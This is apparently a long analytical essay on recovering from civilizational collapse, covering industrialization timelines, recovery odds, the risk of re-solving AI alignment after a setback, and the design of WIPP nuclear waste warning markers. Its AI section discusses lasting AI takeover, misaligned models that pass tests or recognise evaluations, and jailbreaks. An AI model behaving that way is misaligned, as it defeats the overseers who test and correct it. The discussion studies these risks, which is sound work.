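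Britain industrialized roughly 10,000 years after farming began. An average wait of 10,000 years between farming and industry therefore fits this single case best, but an average of 2,500 or 125,000 years would make the observed wait only about five times less likely. The case is strong evidence against an average of a thousand years or less, but it rules out little else. Historians of industry also necessarily live after an industrial revolution, so they would see one in their past even if it had been very unlikely.

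Survivors would depend less on lucky inventions than the Romans and the Song did, because they would know that industry was possible. They would still need a reason to build machines. If high wages pushed the British to mechanize, high wages in a depopulated world with plenty of land might push survivors to do the same, though small markets would give a factory few customers. A more serious problem, raised by a commenter on Rodriguez's draft, is that output might not grow faster than population if fuel and ores cost more than they did the first time. People would then stay poor indefinitely, because each improvement in farming would feed a larger population and leave little for industry.

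### Estimates of the time needed

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, estimates that going from foraging to a modern developed economy would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 for the stage of development that Wand and Hoyer measured, and 500 more to reach the level of today's richest countries. He bases the 500-year figure on the share of people who work on farms, which began to fall around 1500. He bases the 2,000-year figure partly on how long the longest prehistoric downturns lasted, which is a poor guide because the people who lived through them were not relearning how to farm.

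Jehn's total assumes that the climate is good and that people complete every step. He thinks a return to pre-industrial society is likely, but he is much less sure about industry, because it arose only once and people have used up many of the most accessible resources. His timetable is based on the history of people who inherited nothing from an earlier industrial society, so it is probably too long for survivors who can read old textbooks.

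Rodriguez gets much shorter times by estimating how much an inheritance would speed up industrialization. She starts with a random wait of the kind described above, which averages 10,000 years in her main case and about 90,000 in her pessimistic case. The pessimistic case assumes Britain was so lucky that only a tenth of possible histories would have industrialized by now. She then guesses how several factors would change the pace.

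| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover objects | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Reluctance to use technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All factors multiplied | 2.7–90 times |

Her best guess is 100 to 3,700 years, which she gets by dividing 10,000 years by 90 for the low end and by 2.7 for the high end. Her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years uses the same divisors but starts from 90,000 years. She expects farming to return within years, so the estimate effectively covers the time from farming to the beginning of an industrial revolution. She describes the result as regaining current technology, but Britain needed roughly another 250 years to get from the beginning of its industrial revolution to current technology.

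These ranges are too narrow because they reflect only the uncertainty about the factors in the table, and the wait itself is also random. If the wait averages 10,000 years, industrialization would begin between 500 and 30,000 years after farming in nine tenths of histories. With both sources of uncertainty included, the main case ranges from less than a decade, which is absurd, to about 11,000 years.

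Most of the acceleration comes from institutions and values, and without that factor the main case becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. Rodriguez calls this part of the estimate very speculative, but argues that norms often outlive technologies by centuries and that medieval Europe would have advanced much faster if people had understood the scientific method. Her argument is plausible for habits such as testing a claim before believing it. But a collapse, as defined here, includes the loss of institutions, so survivors could not count on having courts, banks or universities.

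Another commenter on Rodriguez's draft thought that 200 years would be enough, even from foraging. People would need at most a century to reach something like ancient Athens, and another century to industrialize with the help of old machines and diagrams. The commenter argued that ancient rulers spent their surplus on monuments because they didn't know what research could give them, whereas a ruler who knew that cannons and bombers were possible would pay for engineers. This is a good argument about motivation, which has no separate entry in Rodriguez's table, but it depends on people still being able to read the diagrams after a century of foraging and on a city having enough spare food to support the engineers.

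If one region kept its industry, the best comparison would be with countries that industrialized by adopting technology others had already developed. China did this, and the share of its workers in farming fell from about 80 percent to 25 percent in around fifty years. If no region kept its industry but people still had farming, scrap metal and some good libraries, one to five centuries seems a reasonable guess for reindustrialization. If they had lost farming and reading as well, it could take thousands of years.

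### The odds of recovering before extinction

To turn times into odds, Rodriguez treats recovery as a race against natural extinction. If extinction takes T years on average and recovery takes t, and each has a constant chance of happening every year, then the probability that recovery comes first is

P = T / (T + t)

She takes her values of T from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). The next table shows the odds recalculated from her times.

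| Average time to recover | Odds if T is 870,000 years | Odds if T is 14,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 111 years | 99.99% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 79.1% |
| 33,000 years | 96.3% | 29.8% |

Her headline range is 97 to 99.99 percent, using the longer T. The low end should be 96 percent. She seems to have rounded 2.7 up to 3 before dividing, which makes little difference.

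The choice of T matters far more, and neither value is a best estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used how long humans have already lasted to estimate upper limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 870,000, the genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, would have had only a 10 percent chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is probably lower. The limit of 1 in 14,000 is extremely cautious, because at that risk *Homo sapiens* would have had about one chance in a million of surviving its first 200,000 years. Rodriguez treats these upper limits as the actual risk, so her handling of natural extinction makes her odds too low.

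Other parts of the method make the odds too high. The formula gives every society some chance of industrializing each year, forever, so it rules out permanent stagnation and only extinction can prevent recovery. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that some obstacle, such as the poverty trap described above, would hold people back for good. If that chance were 10 percent, the odds of recovery would fall to between 87 and 90 percent, and the difference between 100 and 33,000 years would hardly matter.

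Climate could be such an obstacle. By the time Rodriguez released her rough draft, she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme warming. Farming might become much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If nobody could farm for 200,000 years, and natural risks had a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would have about a 79 percent chance of surviving until farming became possible again.

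The formula also leaves out further collapses during rebuilding. Suppose that rebuilding needs 500 uninterrupted years and that any collapse sends people back to the start. If collapses came at random every 500 years on average, rebuilding would take about 860 years on average. If they came every 250 years, it would take about 1,600. These delays are tolerable, but they grow exponentially with the number of uninterrupted years that rebuilding needs. If it needed 2,500 and collapses came every 250 years on average, rebuilding would take more than five million years on average. The societies that Wand and Hoyer studied got through many crises because they rarely lost everything.

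William MacAskill is nearly as optimistic as Rodriguez. He puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at "well over 95%", even if a catastrophe killed 99.9 percent of people and left about 8 million. He sets no deadline, so his estimate is compatible with thousands of years of poverty and with most of Jehn's timetable, though he and Jehn disagree, mainly about its last step.

Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, reaches a similar view in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*. He summarized it in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, the script of a video about MacAskill's book. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction and also unlikely to be permanent. Survivors might avoid extinction fairly easily and still never rebuild, so evidence that people can feed themselves after a disaster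 supports only his first conclusion.

The agreement among these researchers is weaker evidence than it looks because they were largely working from the same arguments. Rodriguez's draft draws heavily on conversations with Belfield and Dartnell, and MacAskill gave her guidance. Given how little anyone knows about stagnation, a roughly 90 percent chance of eventual recovery is easier to defend than 99.99 percent, provided the climate still allows farming across much of the world.

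### A model of repeated collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated 1,000 years of repeated collapse and recovery. They wanted to know how much of the time a civilization would be active, partly because astronomers searching for other civilizations could miss a dormant one.

In their model, a civilization's technology grows and its resources shrink by fixed amounts each year. The civilization collapses when its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. Technology then drops to some fraction of its former level, and nothing happens for a number of years, called the recovery delay. After that, the resource stock returns to a set share of its original size, called the recovery fraction, and growth resumes. The researchers ran the model 200 times for each of ten imagined futures. In seven of them, civilization collapsed in every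 run. The share of time civilization was active ranged from 38 to 100 percent.

The worst result, for a future called "Living with the Land", can be worked out by hand. People start with 600 units of resources and use 2.5 a year, so the stock lasts 240 years. After each collapse, they wait 100 years and get back a tenth of the original stock, or 60 units, which lasts 24 years. Over 1,000 years, they are active for the first 240 years and six spells of 24, or 384 years in total. If they got back a fifth of the original stock each time, they would be active for 480 years.

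That arithmetic also explains why Blanco and colleagues found that the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually mattered most. They suggest that archives and seed banks could raise the recovery fraction, and that cutting resource use may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing the risk of disasters. The second suggestion depends on numbers they chose, including a disaster risk of zero in three of the seven futures that always collapse. They derived most of their inputs from the stories behind the ten futures, and say the values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation.

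The model cannot give the odds of recovery, because recovery always follows the delay. A civilization counts as "active" as long as it has some resources left, even if it has not regained its old technology. In "Living with the Land", each collapse destroys four fifths of the technology, and 24 years of growth restores very little. From the third rebuilding onward, technology peaks at less than a fifth of its level at the start of the simulation, yet the civilization still counts as active.

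The model also assumes that resources return to the same level after every collapse, so people rebuilding for the sixth time have as much to work with as those rebuilding for the first. That may be reasonable for forests and rivers, which renew themselves, and partly for metal, which people can melt down and reuse. It is wrong for coal, because each industrial society would leave less of it within easy reach, so later recoveries could take longer or stall at an earlier stage.

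## The risk of building dangerous AI a second time

If people fully recover from a collapse, they will eventually be able to build advanced AI again. In December 2025, William MacAskill described a version of this problem in which the first attempt goes well. A civilization builds superintelligence and solves *alignment* (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend), but then loses its technology in a later disaster, and its descendants have to solve alignment again. He called the extra danger this creates *Sisyphus risk*, after the man in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

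### MacAskill's model

Let p be the chance that the first passage through the time of perils ends in existential catastrophe. If it does not, let q be the chance that a catastrophic setback follows. MacAskill supposes that the rerun is as dangerous as the first run. For the rerun to end in catastrophe, people must survive the first run (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and then fail (p), so

total risk = p + (1 − p) × q × p

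He sets p at about 17 percent, Toby Ord's estimate for all existential risks over a century, and assumes that q is 10 percent. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total from 17 to 18.4 percent.

Setbacks could also happen more than once. If p and q never change, people at the start of every run face the same eventual risk, E, so it appears on both sides of the equation:

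E = p + (1 − p) × q × E

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With the same numbers, E is 18.5 percent, so allowing for a third or fourth run makes almost no difference. It matters more if setbacks are common. E rises to 29 percent when q is 50 percent, and to 67 percent when q is 90 percent. At MacAskill's original figures, lowering p by one point still reduces E about six times as much as lowering q by one point, because people face p in every run.

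The model has a larger effect on the importance of disasters that rarely kill everyone. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 percent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a nuclear war after superintelligence causes a setback, and a 10 percent chance that the rerun then ends in existential catastrophe. That adds 0.5 percentage points of existential risk, five times the direct risk.

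Some readers thought 10 percent was too high for q. One pointed out that robots can't catch a disease and don't need farms, and that a few AI systems could hold expert knowledge of nearly every field. Another expected survivors to have superintelligent advice for the first couple of decades, which could help them keep some of the machines running. MacAskill replies to such objections that rival powers might each control superintelligent systems for decades before anyone made the world secure, and that AI could make weapons cheaper in the meantime. The objections seem strong for a pandemic that leaves data centers standing and weaker for a nuclear war. They hardly apply if AI caused the collapse, since survivors would have no aligned superintelligence to ask.

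### When AI causes the setback

In MacAskill's model, people suffer a setback only after they have solved alignment. The survivors of an AI catastrophe would be descended from people who had failed, either to align AI or to stop others from misusing it. His method can be adapted to their case, purely as an illustration. Suppose each run ends in one of these ways:

- permanent disaster, such as extinction or a lasting AI takeover, with probability a
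- recoverable disaster, meaning a collapse whose survivors are free to rebuild, with probability b
- safety, with probability c

After a recoverable disaster, people regain the ability to build advanced AI with probability r. The chance of eventual safety, S, is then

S = c + b × r × S

S = c / (1 − br)

If a and b are each 0.1, c is 0.8 and r is 0.9, then S is 0.8 / 0.91, or about 0.88. If recovery were impossible, S would be 0.8, so the chance to try again adds about eight percentage points.

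People can survive an AI disaster without being able to recover from it. MacAskill has written that the human species continues in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity. In most of those worlds, people could not rebuild without the AI's permission. Someone can therefore think both that AI is unlikely to cause extinction and that recoverable disasters are rare.

Just after a collapse, the chance of eventual safety is r × S, or 79 percent. If the rerun has the same odds as the first run, the collapse lowers humanity's prospects only because people might never recover. The next table keeps r and the first run's odds the same but changes the odds in every later run.

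| Later runs (a / b / c) | Chance of eventual safety before the first run | Chance just after a first collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Safer (5% / 5% / 90%) | 88% | 85% |
| The same (10% / 10% / 80%) | 88% | 79% |
| More dangerous (20% / 20% / 60%) | 87% | 66% |
| Much more dangerous (40% / 20% / 40%) | 84% | 44% |

The middle column barely changes because only 9 percent of histories include a rerun, but the odds in the rerun matter a great deal to people living after a collapse.

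### Earlier models of repeated collapse

Arepo, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, developed several models of repeated collapse before MacAskill published his. In the simplest, a civilization moves between stages, such as preindustrial, industrial and the time of perils. The probability of each move stays the same however often the civilization has collapsed. It can go extinct, or it can settle other star systems, which the model treats as permanent safety. In the more complex models, each collapse can make later attempts harder.

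*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) separates the present time of perils from all later ones. People in a later one would have to get through their own equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis just to return to today's technology. They could learn from a past catastrophe and an earlier civilization's machines, but they would have almost no fossil fuels. The assumption about fossil fuels is too pessimistic for a collapse in the next few decades, when plenty of coal would remain.

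*Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a later post in the series, turned the models into calculators that take a user's guesses and give the chance that humanity eventually settles other stars. The table shows four sets of guesses, three by the post's author and one by David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters. The last column shows what percentage of that chance humanity would lose by falling back to preindustrial technology, with extinction counted as a 100 percent loss.

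| Guesses | Chance from today | Chance after falling to preindustrial technology | Share of the chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator, example | 52% | 23% | 56% |
| Full calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 44% |
| Full calculator, Denkenberger | 62% | 45% | 27% |
| Full calculator, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 17% |

In the adapted model, the equivalent loss is 10 percent if later runs have the same odds as the first. All four sets of guesses imply a larger loss. In the simple calculator's example, most of the loss would remain even after people rebuilt, because a civilization back in the time of perils would have only a 28 percent chance.

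The calculators treat AI like the other dangers, giving each a yearly probability for as long as people have the technology. This suits nuclear weapons, but *Two tools* acknowledges that it probably doesn't suit advanced AI, since its arrival would quickly lead to extinction, to lasting security, or to ordinary life with a powerful new tool. Blanco and colleagues' simulations of collapse and recovery have a similar problem. They count AI misalignment as part of a fixed yearly hazard, so a society that has just started rebuilding faces the same hazard as one at its technological peak.

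Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, focused on resources. Each civilization uses the easiest ones first, so the next takes longer to make the same progress. If d is the yearly risk of collapse, N is the number of years the first civilization needs to get through the time of perils, and f is the factor by which each collapse slows progress, the chance that civilization number k gets through without collapsing is

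P = (1 − d)^(N × f^(k − 1))

Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and the time of perils lasts 120 years. It began in 1945, so 40 years were left when Arepo wrote, and the chance of getting through them is 96 percent. After a collapse, people would have to start the 120 years again, and their chance would be 89 percent even if progress were no slower. If progress were 1.4 times slower, they would need 170 years and have an 84 percent chance. The chance falls to 62 percent at four times slower and 15 percent at sixteen times slower. By comparing 15 percent with 96 percent, Arepo concludes that a single collapse could be 84 percent as bad as extinction.

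That comparison treats a second collapse as final, although the argument is about people who recover from collapses. If progress slowed by a factor of only 1.4 after each collapse and people always recovered, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one of the next three civilizations got through. Arepo also overstates how quickly the odds fall in this case, by equating the fourth civilization's prospects at a factor of 1.4 with the second's at a factor of four, when the formula gives the fifth civilization those prospects. But if each collapse slowed progress by a factor of sixteen, further attempts would be almost worthless, because the next passage would take about 30,000 years.

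Michael Dickens, commenting on the post, thought that its low-hanging fruit analogy applied to recovery. Using up easy resources makes it harder to rebuild, but a society that has rebuilt may be no worse off than before. In the adapted model, depletion would then lower r but leave c unchanged. Arepo has a good reply for nuclear war, because a society that develops slowly spends more years with weapons that could destroy it. But much of the danger from AI comes when developers build and deploy systems more capable than any before. If scarce energy and chips put more years between those steps, safety researchers would have longer to study each generation of systems. Depletion could therefore lower the risk from AI the second time while raising the overall risk.

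### Chance and ignorance

These models give each run an independent chance of failure that either stays the same or rises from one run to the next. A commenter on MacAskill's model objected that alignment might not work that way. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads on the first toss, and so does a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, if nobody knows which. If the first toss is heads, the fair coin still has a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss, but the trick coin is certain to land heads again. Similarly, if alignment is either easy every time or hard every time, a civilization that solved it once could solve it again, and most of the AI part of Sisyphus risk disappears.

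This reasoning leads to a much worse conclusion after an AI catastrophe, because the failure is evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose people think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 5 percent failure rate, or hard, with a 50 percent failure rate.

1. Before the first run, the chance of failure is the average of 5 and 50 percent, or 27.5 percent.
2. Failure is ten times as likely if alignment is hard. After one failure, the odds are therefore ten to one that it is hard, which is a probability of about 91 percent.
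3. The chance of failing again is 0.91 × 50 percent plus 0.09 × 5 percent, or about 46 percent.

After a success, the same method gives a failure rate of about 21 percent for the next attempt. A rerun would therefore be more than twice as likely to fail after a failure as after a success, even if the two societies were otherwise identical.

This difference also affects the chance of eventually reaching safety. Suppose half of all failures are recoverable and r is still 0.9. Survivors then have a 74 percent chance of reaching safety if every run carries an independent 27.5 percent risk, but only a 61 percent chance if the uncertainty is about whether alignment is easy or hard.

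The 5 and 50 percent figures are made up, but it is uncertain how hard alignment will be. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares possible levels of difficulty to inventing the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo program, and solving P versus NP, a famously difficult problem in computer science. It expresses skepticism that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but finds little evidence against it being as hard as the Apollo program.

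How much survivors should learn from the first failure depends on what caused it, because the mathematics of training neural networks would be the same the second time but the companies, governments and wars would be different. If careful engineers had used the best available methods and their AI still turned against people, that would be strong evidence that AI is hard to align. If a company had switched off its monitoring to meet a deadline, the evidence would be much weaker. If terrorists had used an obedient AI to design a pathogen, their attack would show that people can misuse AI but not that AI is hard to align.

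MacAskill agreed that the risk in a rerun after success should be lower than the original risk. He added that decisions should focus on cases where effort could change the outcome, rather than those where takeover is almost certain or almost impossible whatever people do. That may be sound advice for someone deciding how to spend money today, but it doesn't make the cases people can influence more likely. A survivor estimating the danger would still have to take seriously the possibility that alignment is extremely hard.

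### Why a rerun could be safer or more dangerous

Descendants would have some advantages. One commenter on MacAskill's model expected them to know very early that a previous civilization had reached something like human-level AI, and thought this would transform how they governed AI. They could spend generations debating what to allow before anyone had a working computer. The first time, most governments paid little attention to advanced AI until companies were already competing to build it. Descendants could also design new institutions after learning how the old ones failed, without having to persuade the people who ran the old ones to give up power. MacAskill doubts, however, that the memory of a catastrophe would make people much more careful.

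The same knowledge would attract people who wanted to build AI. Researchers spent decades trying other approaches before neural networks succeeded, and most investors ignored the field. Descendants who knew which approach had worked, and how much money it had made, might invest in it as soon as they had suitable chips. AI could then arrive when their laws and scientific institutions were younger than ours are now. A shortage of chips would slow them down more than anything else.

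MacAskill expects a rerun to be more dangerous because he thinks present society is handling AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar. If so, a society chosen at random would probably do worse. In his example, the existential risk from AI is 5 percent in the first run and 20 percent in a rerun, with a 10 percent chance of a setback between them. Sisyphus risk then adds about 1.9 percentage points, nearly two fifths of the original risk.

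If the first society caused an AI catastrophe, it was probably more careless or less lucky than average, and the next might well do better. The failure is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes a second failure more likely, but also that the people who tried it did badly, which suggests others could improve on their attempt. Survivors would need to know how the failure happened to tell which mattered more.

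Politics could also be worse after a collapse. MacAskill suspects that democracy would be less common if history were rerun, though he admits that people in democracies may be biased toward thinking so. Survivors might also inherit nuclear weapons or instructions for making pathogens without the inspectors, laboratories and habits that had kept them under control.

Uneven recovery could reduce competition. If one region kept its industry and led everyone else by fifty years, its AI developers would have less reason to hurry. MacAskill sees a similar advantage in a world with fewer great powers, because fewer countries could start a catastrophic war, though he also warns that a single dominant power could become a tyranny. A region's move toward dominance could also provoke an attack. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, points out that countries may attack first if they expect a rival to use AI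 to take permanent control, even if they believe the AI itself is benign. The descendants of people who survived an AI catastrophe would have even more reason to attack.

### AI knowledge and alignment knowledge

MacAskill thinks a setback would destroy most alignment knowledge unless people took special care to preserve it. Nearly all of it is stored on drives that decay without upkeep, and most of the few researchers with the practical skill would be dead or too busy with more urgent work to write textbooks on alignment.

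One of his commenters replied that the amount of alignment knowledge lost matters less than how much people remember about building AI relative to making it safe. People who forgot both would be roughly where researchers were the first time, but people who remembered only how to build AI could reach the dangerous stage sooner and less prepared.

This imbalance is quite likely, because the basic ideas for building AI are short. Another commenter thought the most important ones would fit in a small book, though engineers would have to do a lot of work to apply them. The central recipe is to train a very large neural network to predict text, reward it for good answers, and use more chips and data to improve it. Any decent encyclopedia from the 2020s would contain that much. Much of what safety researchers know is more particular, such as which tests a model has learned to recognize, or which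 fix hid a problem without removing it. Alignment mistakes are also harder to notice, because a misaligned model may appear to work perfectly, whereas a model built from the wrong recipe won't work.

The commenter who raised the question of balance later wondered whether keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might be an advantage. If a shortage of chips held AI back, researchers who knew the theory could study small, weak models for decades before anyone could train a dangerous one. A recovering society probably would be short of chips, but someone would have to fund safety research while AI was still too weak to frighten people.

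Salib argued that descendants might not need to preserve alignment methods, because they could rediscover them. Many current methods are closely related to those that make AI capable. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers reward a model for good results, which can make it better at programming or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. If alignment is fairly easy and depends on tools like this, anyone who can build advanced AI will probably learn to align it too. Salib added that nobody knows whether today's methods will work on superintelligence.

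A rebuilding society would be most likely to rediscover fixes for AI failures that its developers can measure. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic note that public tests already exist for many common problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Progress is much harder to check on other problems, such as supervising a system whose output people can't fully judge or getting a model to reveal what it knows. The society would have commercial reasons to fix the measurable problems, since customers dislike a model that lies to them, but it could easily leave the others unsolved.

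Salib was responding to MacAskill's case, in which the first civilization's methods had worked. If misaligned AI caused the catastrophe, those methods had failed, and descendants who rediscovered them might run the same tests, get the same good scores and draw the same wrong conclusion. To do better, they would need to know which test had missed the problem or which safeguard had broken, and they could not learn that from papers written before the disaster.

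MacAskill recommends storing durable copies of important alignment research in several places, and thinks this could cost very little relative to the good it might do. Such an archive would save descendants from repeating years of work, although many safety papers also explain how to build AI systems. Only people who lived through the catastrophe could add an account of what went wrong. They would have to recover the logs and question the surviving engineers within the first few years, while many drives were still readable.

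## Marking nuclear waste sites for ten thousand years

An account of what went wrong would help descendants only if they could find it, read it and believe it, perhaps long after the language had changed. The US government has worked on a similar problem for nuclear waste since 1980. Its most detailed plans are for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in the New Mexico desert about 42 kilometers east of Carlsbad.

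Since 1999, workers there have buried waste from nuclear weapons production in rooms cut into a bed of salt 657 meters down. Much of it consists of gloves, rags, tools and glassware contaminated with plutonium. Salt works well because it holds little water and slowly closes around the waste. If nobody disturbs the waste, it should stay there. The main danger is that somebody will drill through it while looking for oil, water or minerals. Salt water lies under high pressure below the repository, and a hole connecting the two could bring radioactive material up to the groundwater or the surface.

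A 1985 rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the site's operators to estimate such releases over 10,000 years. They can count on guards and fences for at most the first 100 years after the site closes. After that they must rely on protections that need no upkeep, and the rule calls for "the most permanent markers, records, and other passive institutional controls practicable". Writing is only about half as old as the period the rule covers. A driller who came across the site near the end of that period might share no language, government or institution with the people who buried the waste.

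### The task force and the two panels

The Department of Energy, which runs WIPP, first took up the question in 1980, when it convened the Human Interference Task Force to work out how to keep people from disturbing buried nuclear waste. Its members published their main report in 1984, along with studies of ancient monuments, archives and long-term communication, and made a credible case that engineers could build markers to last. One member, the linguist Thomas Sebeok, also proposed an "atomic priesthood" to hand the warning down through ritual, and two writers outside the task force suggested breeding cats that would change color near radiation. When some of WIPP's marker designers later showed people the task force's symbol for hazardous waste, several saw digging claws and took its downward arrow as a suggestion to dig.

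Sandia National Laboratories, which calculates WIPP's safety for the department, then convened two panels. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) reports on the first. The panel's four teams imagined the societies that might live near the site and estimated how likely they were to break into it. The Boston team gave separate odds that later people would know exactly what was there, know the place but not the danger, remember it only as a myth, or know nothing about it.

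Two of these teams expected drilling for oil and gas in the area to end within 300 to 500 years, because the fuel would be gone or people would have stopped using it. But if civilization collapsed soon, some of the oil would still be in the ground when survivors' descendants learned to drill for it, possibly long after anyone remembered the repository.

*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes the work of the second panel, which designed the markers. Sandia split the panel's thirteen members into two teams so that their designs would differ. Team A had an architect, a linguist, an anthropologist, an archaeologist, an astronomer and a materials scientist. Team B included David Givens, an anthropologist who had worked for the task force, and Frank Drake, the astronomer who carried out the first modern search for radio signals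 from other civilizations.

### From a mound of earth to a technical record

Both teams adapted a scheme of Givens's that divides the message into levels of increasing detail.

| Level | Content | Team A's design | Team B's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Something made by people is here | Earthworks | Earthworks and standing stones |
| II | It is dangerous | The shape of the earthworks, plus short warnings and carved faces on stone walls | Short texts and drawings on the standing stones |
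| III | What, why, when, where, who and how | Longer texts on the same walls | Longer texts, drawings and maps |
| IV | Detailed explanation with diagrams | Five stone rooms, four of them inside the earthworks | A granite structure at the center and buried capsules |
| V (Team A only) | Complete technical records | Archives elsewhere | Archives elsewhere, without a separate level |

A short warning works best while people can still read its language. As the language died out, the longer messages would become more useful, because scholars need more text to decipher a dead language. Team A wanted each text in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, so that a scholar who could read one version could use it to decode the others. It also left blank space for later people to carve the message again in their own language. Team B added a sighting stone aimed at the North Star.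 The Earth's axis traces a circle in the sky about every 26,000 years, so people could work out when the site had closed by measuring how far the stone was out of line with the star.

Team B also estimated how much of the languages themselves would last. If a language keeps 81 percent of its basic words every thousand years, the share left after 10,000 years is

0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent. Many linguists doubt that words disappear at a constant rate, but English would almost certainly be unreadable to everyone except specialists. Team A assumed that such specialists would always exist somewhere, because literacy has never died out worldwide since people invented writing. Regional history is less reassuring. Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries after their Bronze Age palaces fell around 1200 BCE, and when they began again they used a different script. Nobody could read the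 old one until 1952.

### Building something nobody wants to steal

Weather is the easier problem. Dieter Ast, the materials scientist on Team A, examined a concrete marker at the site of an old underground nuclear test a few miles from WIPP and judged that it had lost at most a millimeter in 30 years. At that rate it would lose about a third of a meter in 10,000 years. That could destroy a small marker, but a block several meters across would lose only part of its bulk.

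People do more damage. Builders stripped most of the smooth outer stone from the pyramids at Giza, and collectors carried off carved stones from Maya cities. Both teams therefore chose cheap materials such as local earth and ordinary granite. Team A proposed cutting the blocks into odd shapes that would not fit into another wall or rest steadily on a flat floor. Its design also made the entrances to the stone rooms too small to remove an inscribed slab in one piece.

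Both designs include many copies of everything, because thieves and erosion would remove some. About a third of Stonehenge's stones are missing, yet archaeologists can still reconstruct its plan. Team B wanted 16 or 32 standing stones in a regular ring, so that later people could work out how many were missing. Small warning disks or capsules of fired clay, glass or ceramic would be buried throughout the soil, where digging or erosion would expose them. Both teams also wanted markers in the filled shafts. They wanted waste sites around the world to share a common design, so that people who understood one site could interpret the others.

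The teams insisted that the messages be true, for practical as well as moral reasons. If an inscription threatened death to anyone who touched a stone, somebody would touch one, stay healthy and disbelieve the rest of the message. For the same reason, Team B would mark only the half square kilometer directly above the waste, because people who drilled elsewhere inside a larger boundary and found nothing might ignore the warning. Being truthful makes the message harder to write. Walking, farming and building houses on the site are safe, so the inscriptions have to explain that the danger lies far below and begins only when somebody drills.

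Team A's own draft falls short of this standard. In its shortest warning, the team forbids digging "before A.D. 12,000", a date that comes from the 10,000-year rule. In a longer text, the team says that by then the waste will be no more hazardous than the ore it came from. But plutonium-239, one of the main radioactive materials at WIPP, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three quarters of it would still be there.

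### Whether shapes alone can convey menace

The teams disagreed most about whether the site could frighten people without words. Michael Brill, the architect on Team A, argued that humans everywhere respond similarly to certain forms because those responses are older than any culture. He drew a field of giant spikes, a landscape of concrete thorns, and a vast black slab that would become unbearably hot in the sun. Team A finally recommended "Menacing Earthworks", huge mounds shaped like lightning bolts that radiate from an empty square. It left the center empty because people usually put what they value most in the middle.

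Team A wrote the project's best-known words, "This place is not a place of honor", to describe what visitors should feel from the layout alone, though people often quote them as a proposed inscription. The actual inscriptions are much plainer and begin with the word "Danger".

Team B wanted a purely functional site. Its earthworks would show that people had built something there, and might form the outline of a warning symbol, but the texts and drawings would explain the danger. Team B put its most detailed information at the center so that visitors would come in and read it. One of its picture sequences shows a person standing, then swallowing something that bears the warning symbol, then lying dead. Team A trusted drawings less because later readers might misunderstand them. It relied instead on carved faces showing horror and nausea, since people recognize such expressions across cultures.

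The evidence for Brill's view is thin. He cited research suggesting that people from different cultures share some landscape preferences, along with theories that these preferences once helped humans survive. But people who like open grassland with a few trees would not necessarily abandon a drilling project because of the shape of a hill. Stonehenge does still move people who know nothing of its builders' culture, as Team A pointed out, but it attracts visitors, and nobody can tell from the stones what the builders meant.

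Some of Brill's teammates had doubts. The linguist Frederick Newmeyer predicted that the site would become one of the architectural marvels of the modern world and that "there will be no keeping people away". Ast thought the markers should inspire awe and admiration, because people look after beautiful things and discard ugly ones. Team A as a whole accepted that a society with medieval technology might use the frightening earthworks for worship or as a meeting place. This would do no harm, because the waste would be so far below, but it would mean that people had not understood the shapes as a warning.

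Maureen Kaplan, the team's archaeologist, wrote a short story in which the markers work, though their shapes do little to deter anyone. Two drillers in the far future arrive at the earthworks, find the carved faces unimpressive and set up their rig. One of them sends a picture of the inscriptions to a colleague who likes old things, and somebody at headquarters gets the ancient Chinese translated. Before the order to stop arrives, the drill breaks on a layer of granite the builders had placed there. The crew is saved by the granite, scholars and a communications network, but a society rebuilding after a collapse might have drilling rigs long before it had the scholars or the network.

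### The odds the experts gave

In January 1992, decision analysts helped the panel turn its opinions into probabilities. They asked how likely the markers were to survive and, if they did, how likely various intruders were to read the message correctly. The panel answered for societies with higher technology than today's, similar technology and lower technology. Because the second probability assumes that the markers survive, multiplying the two gives the chance that the whole system works:

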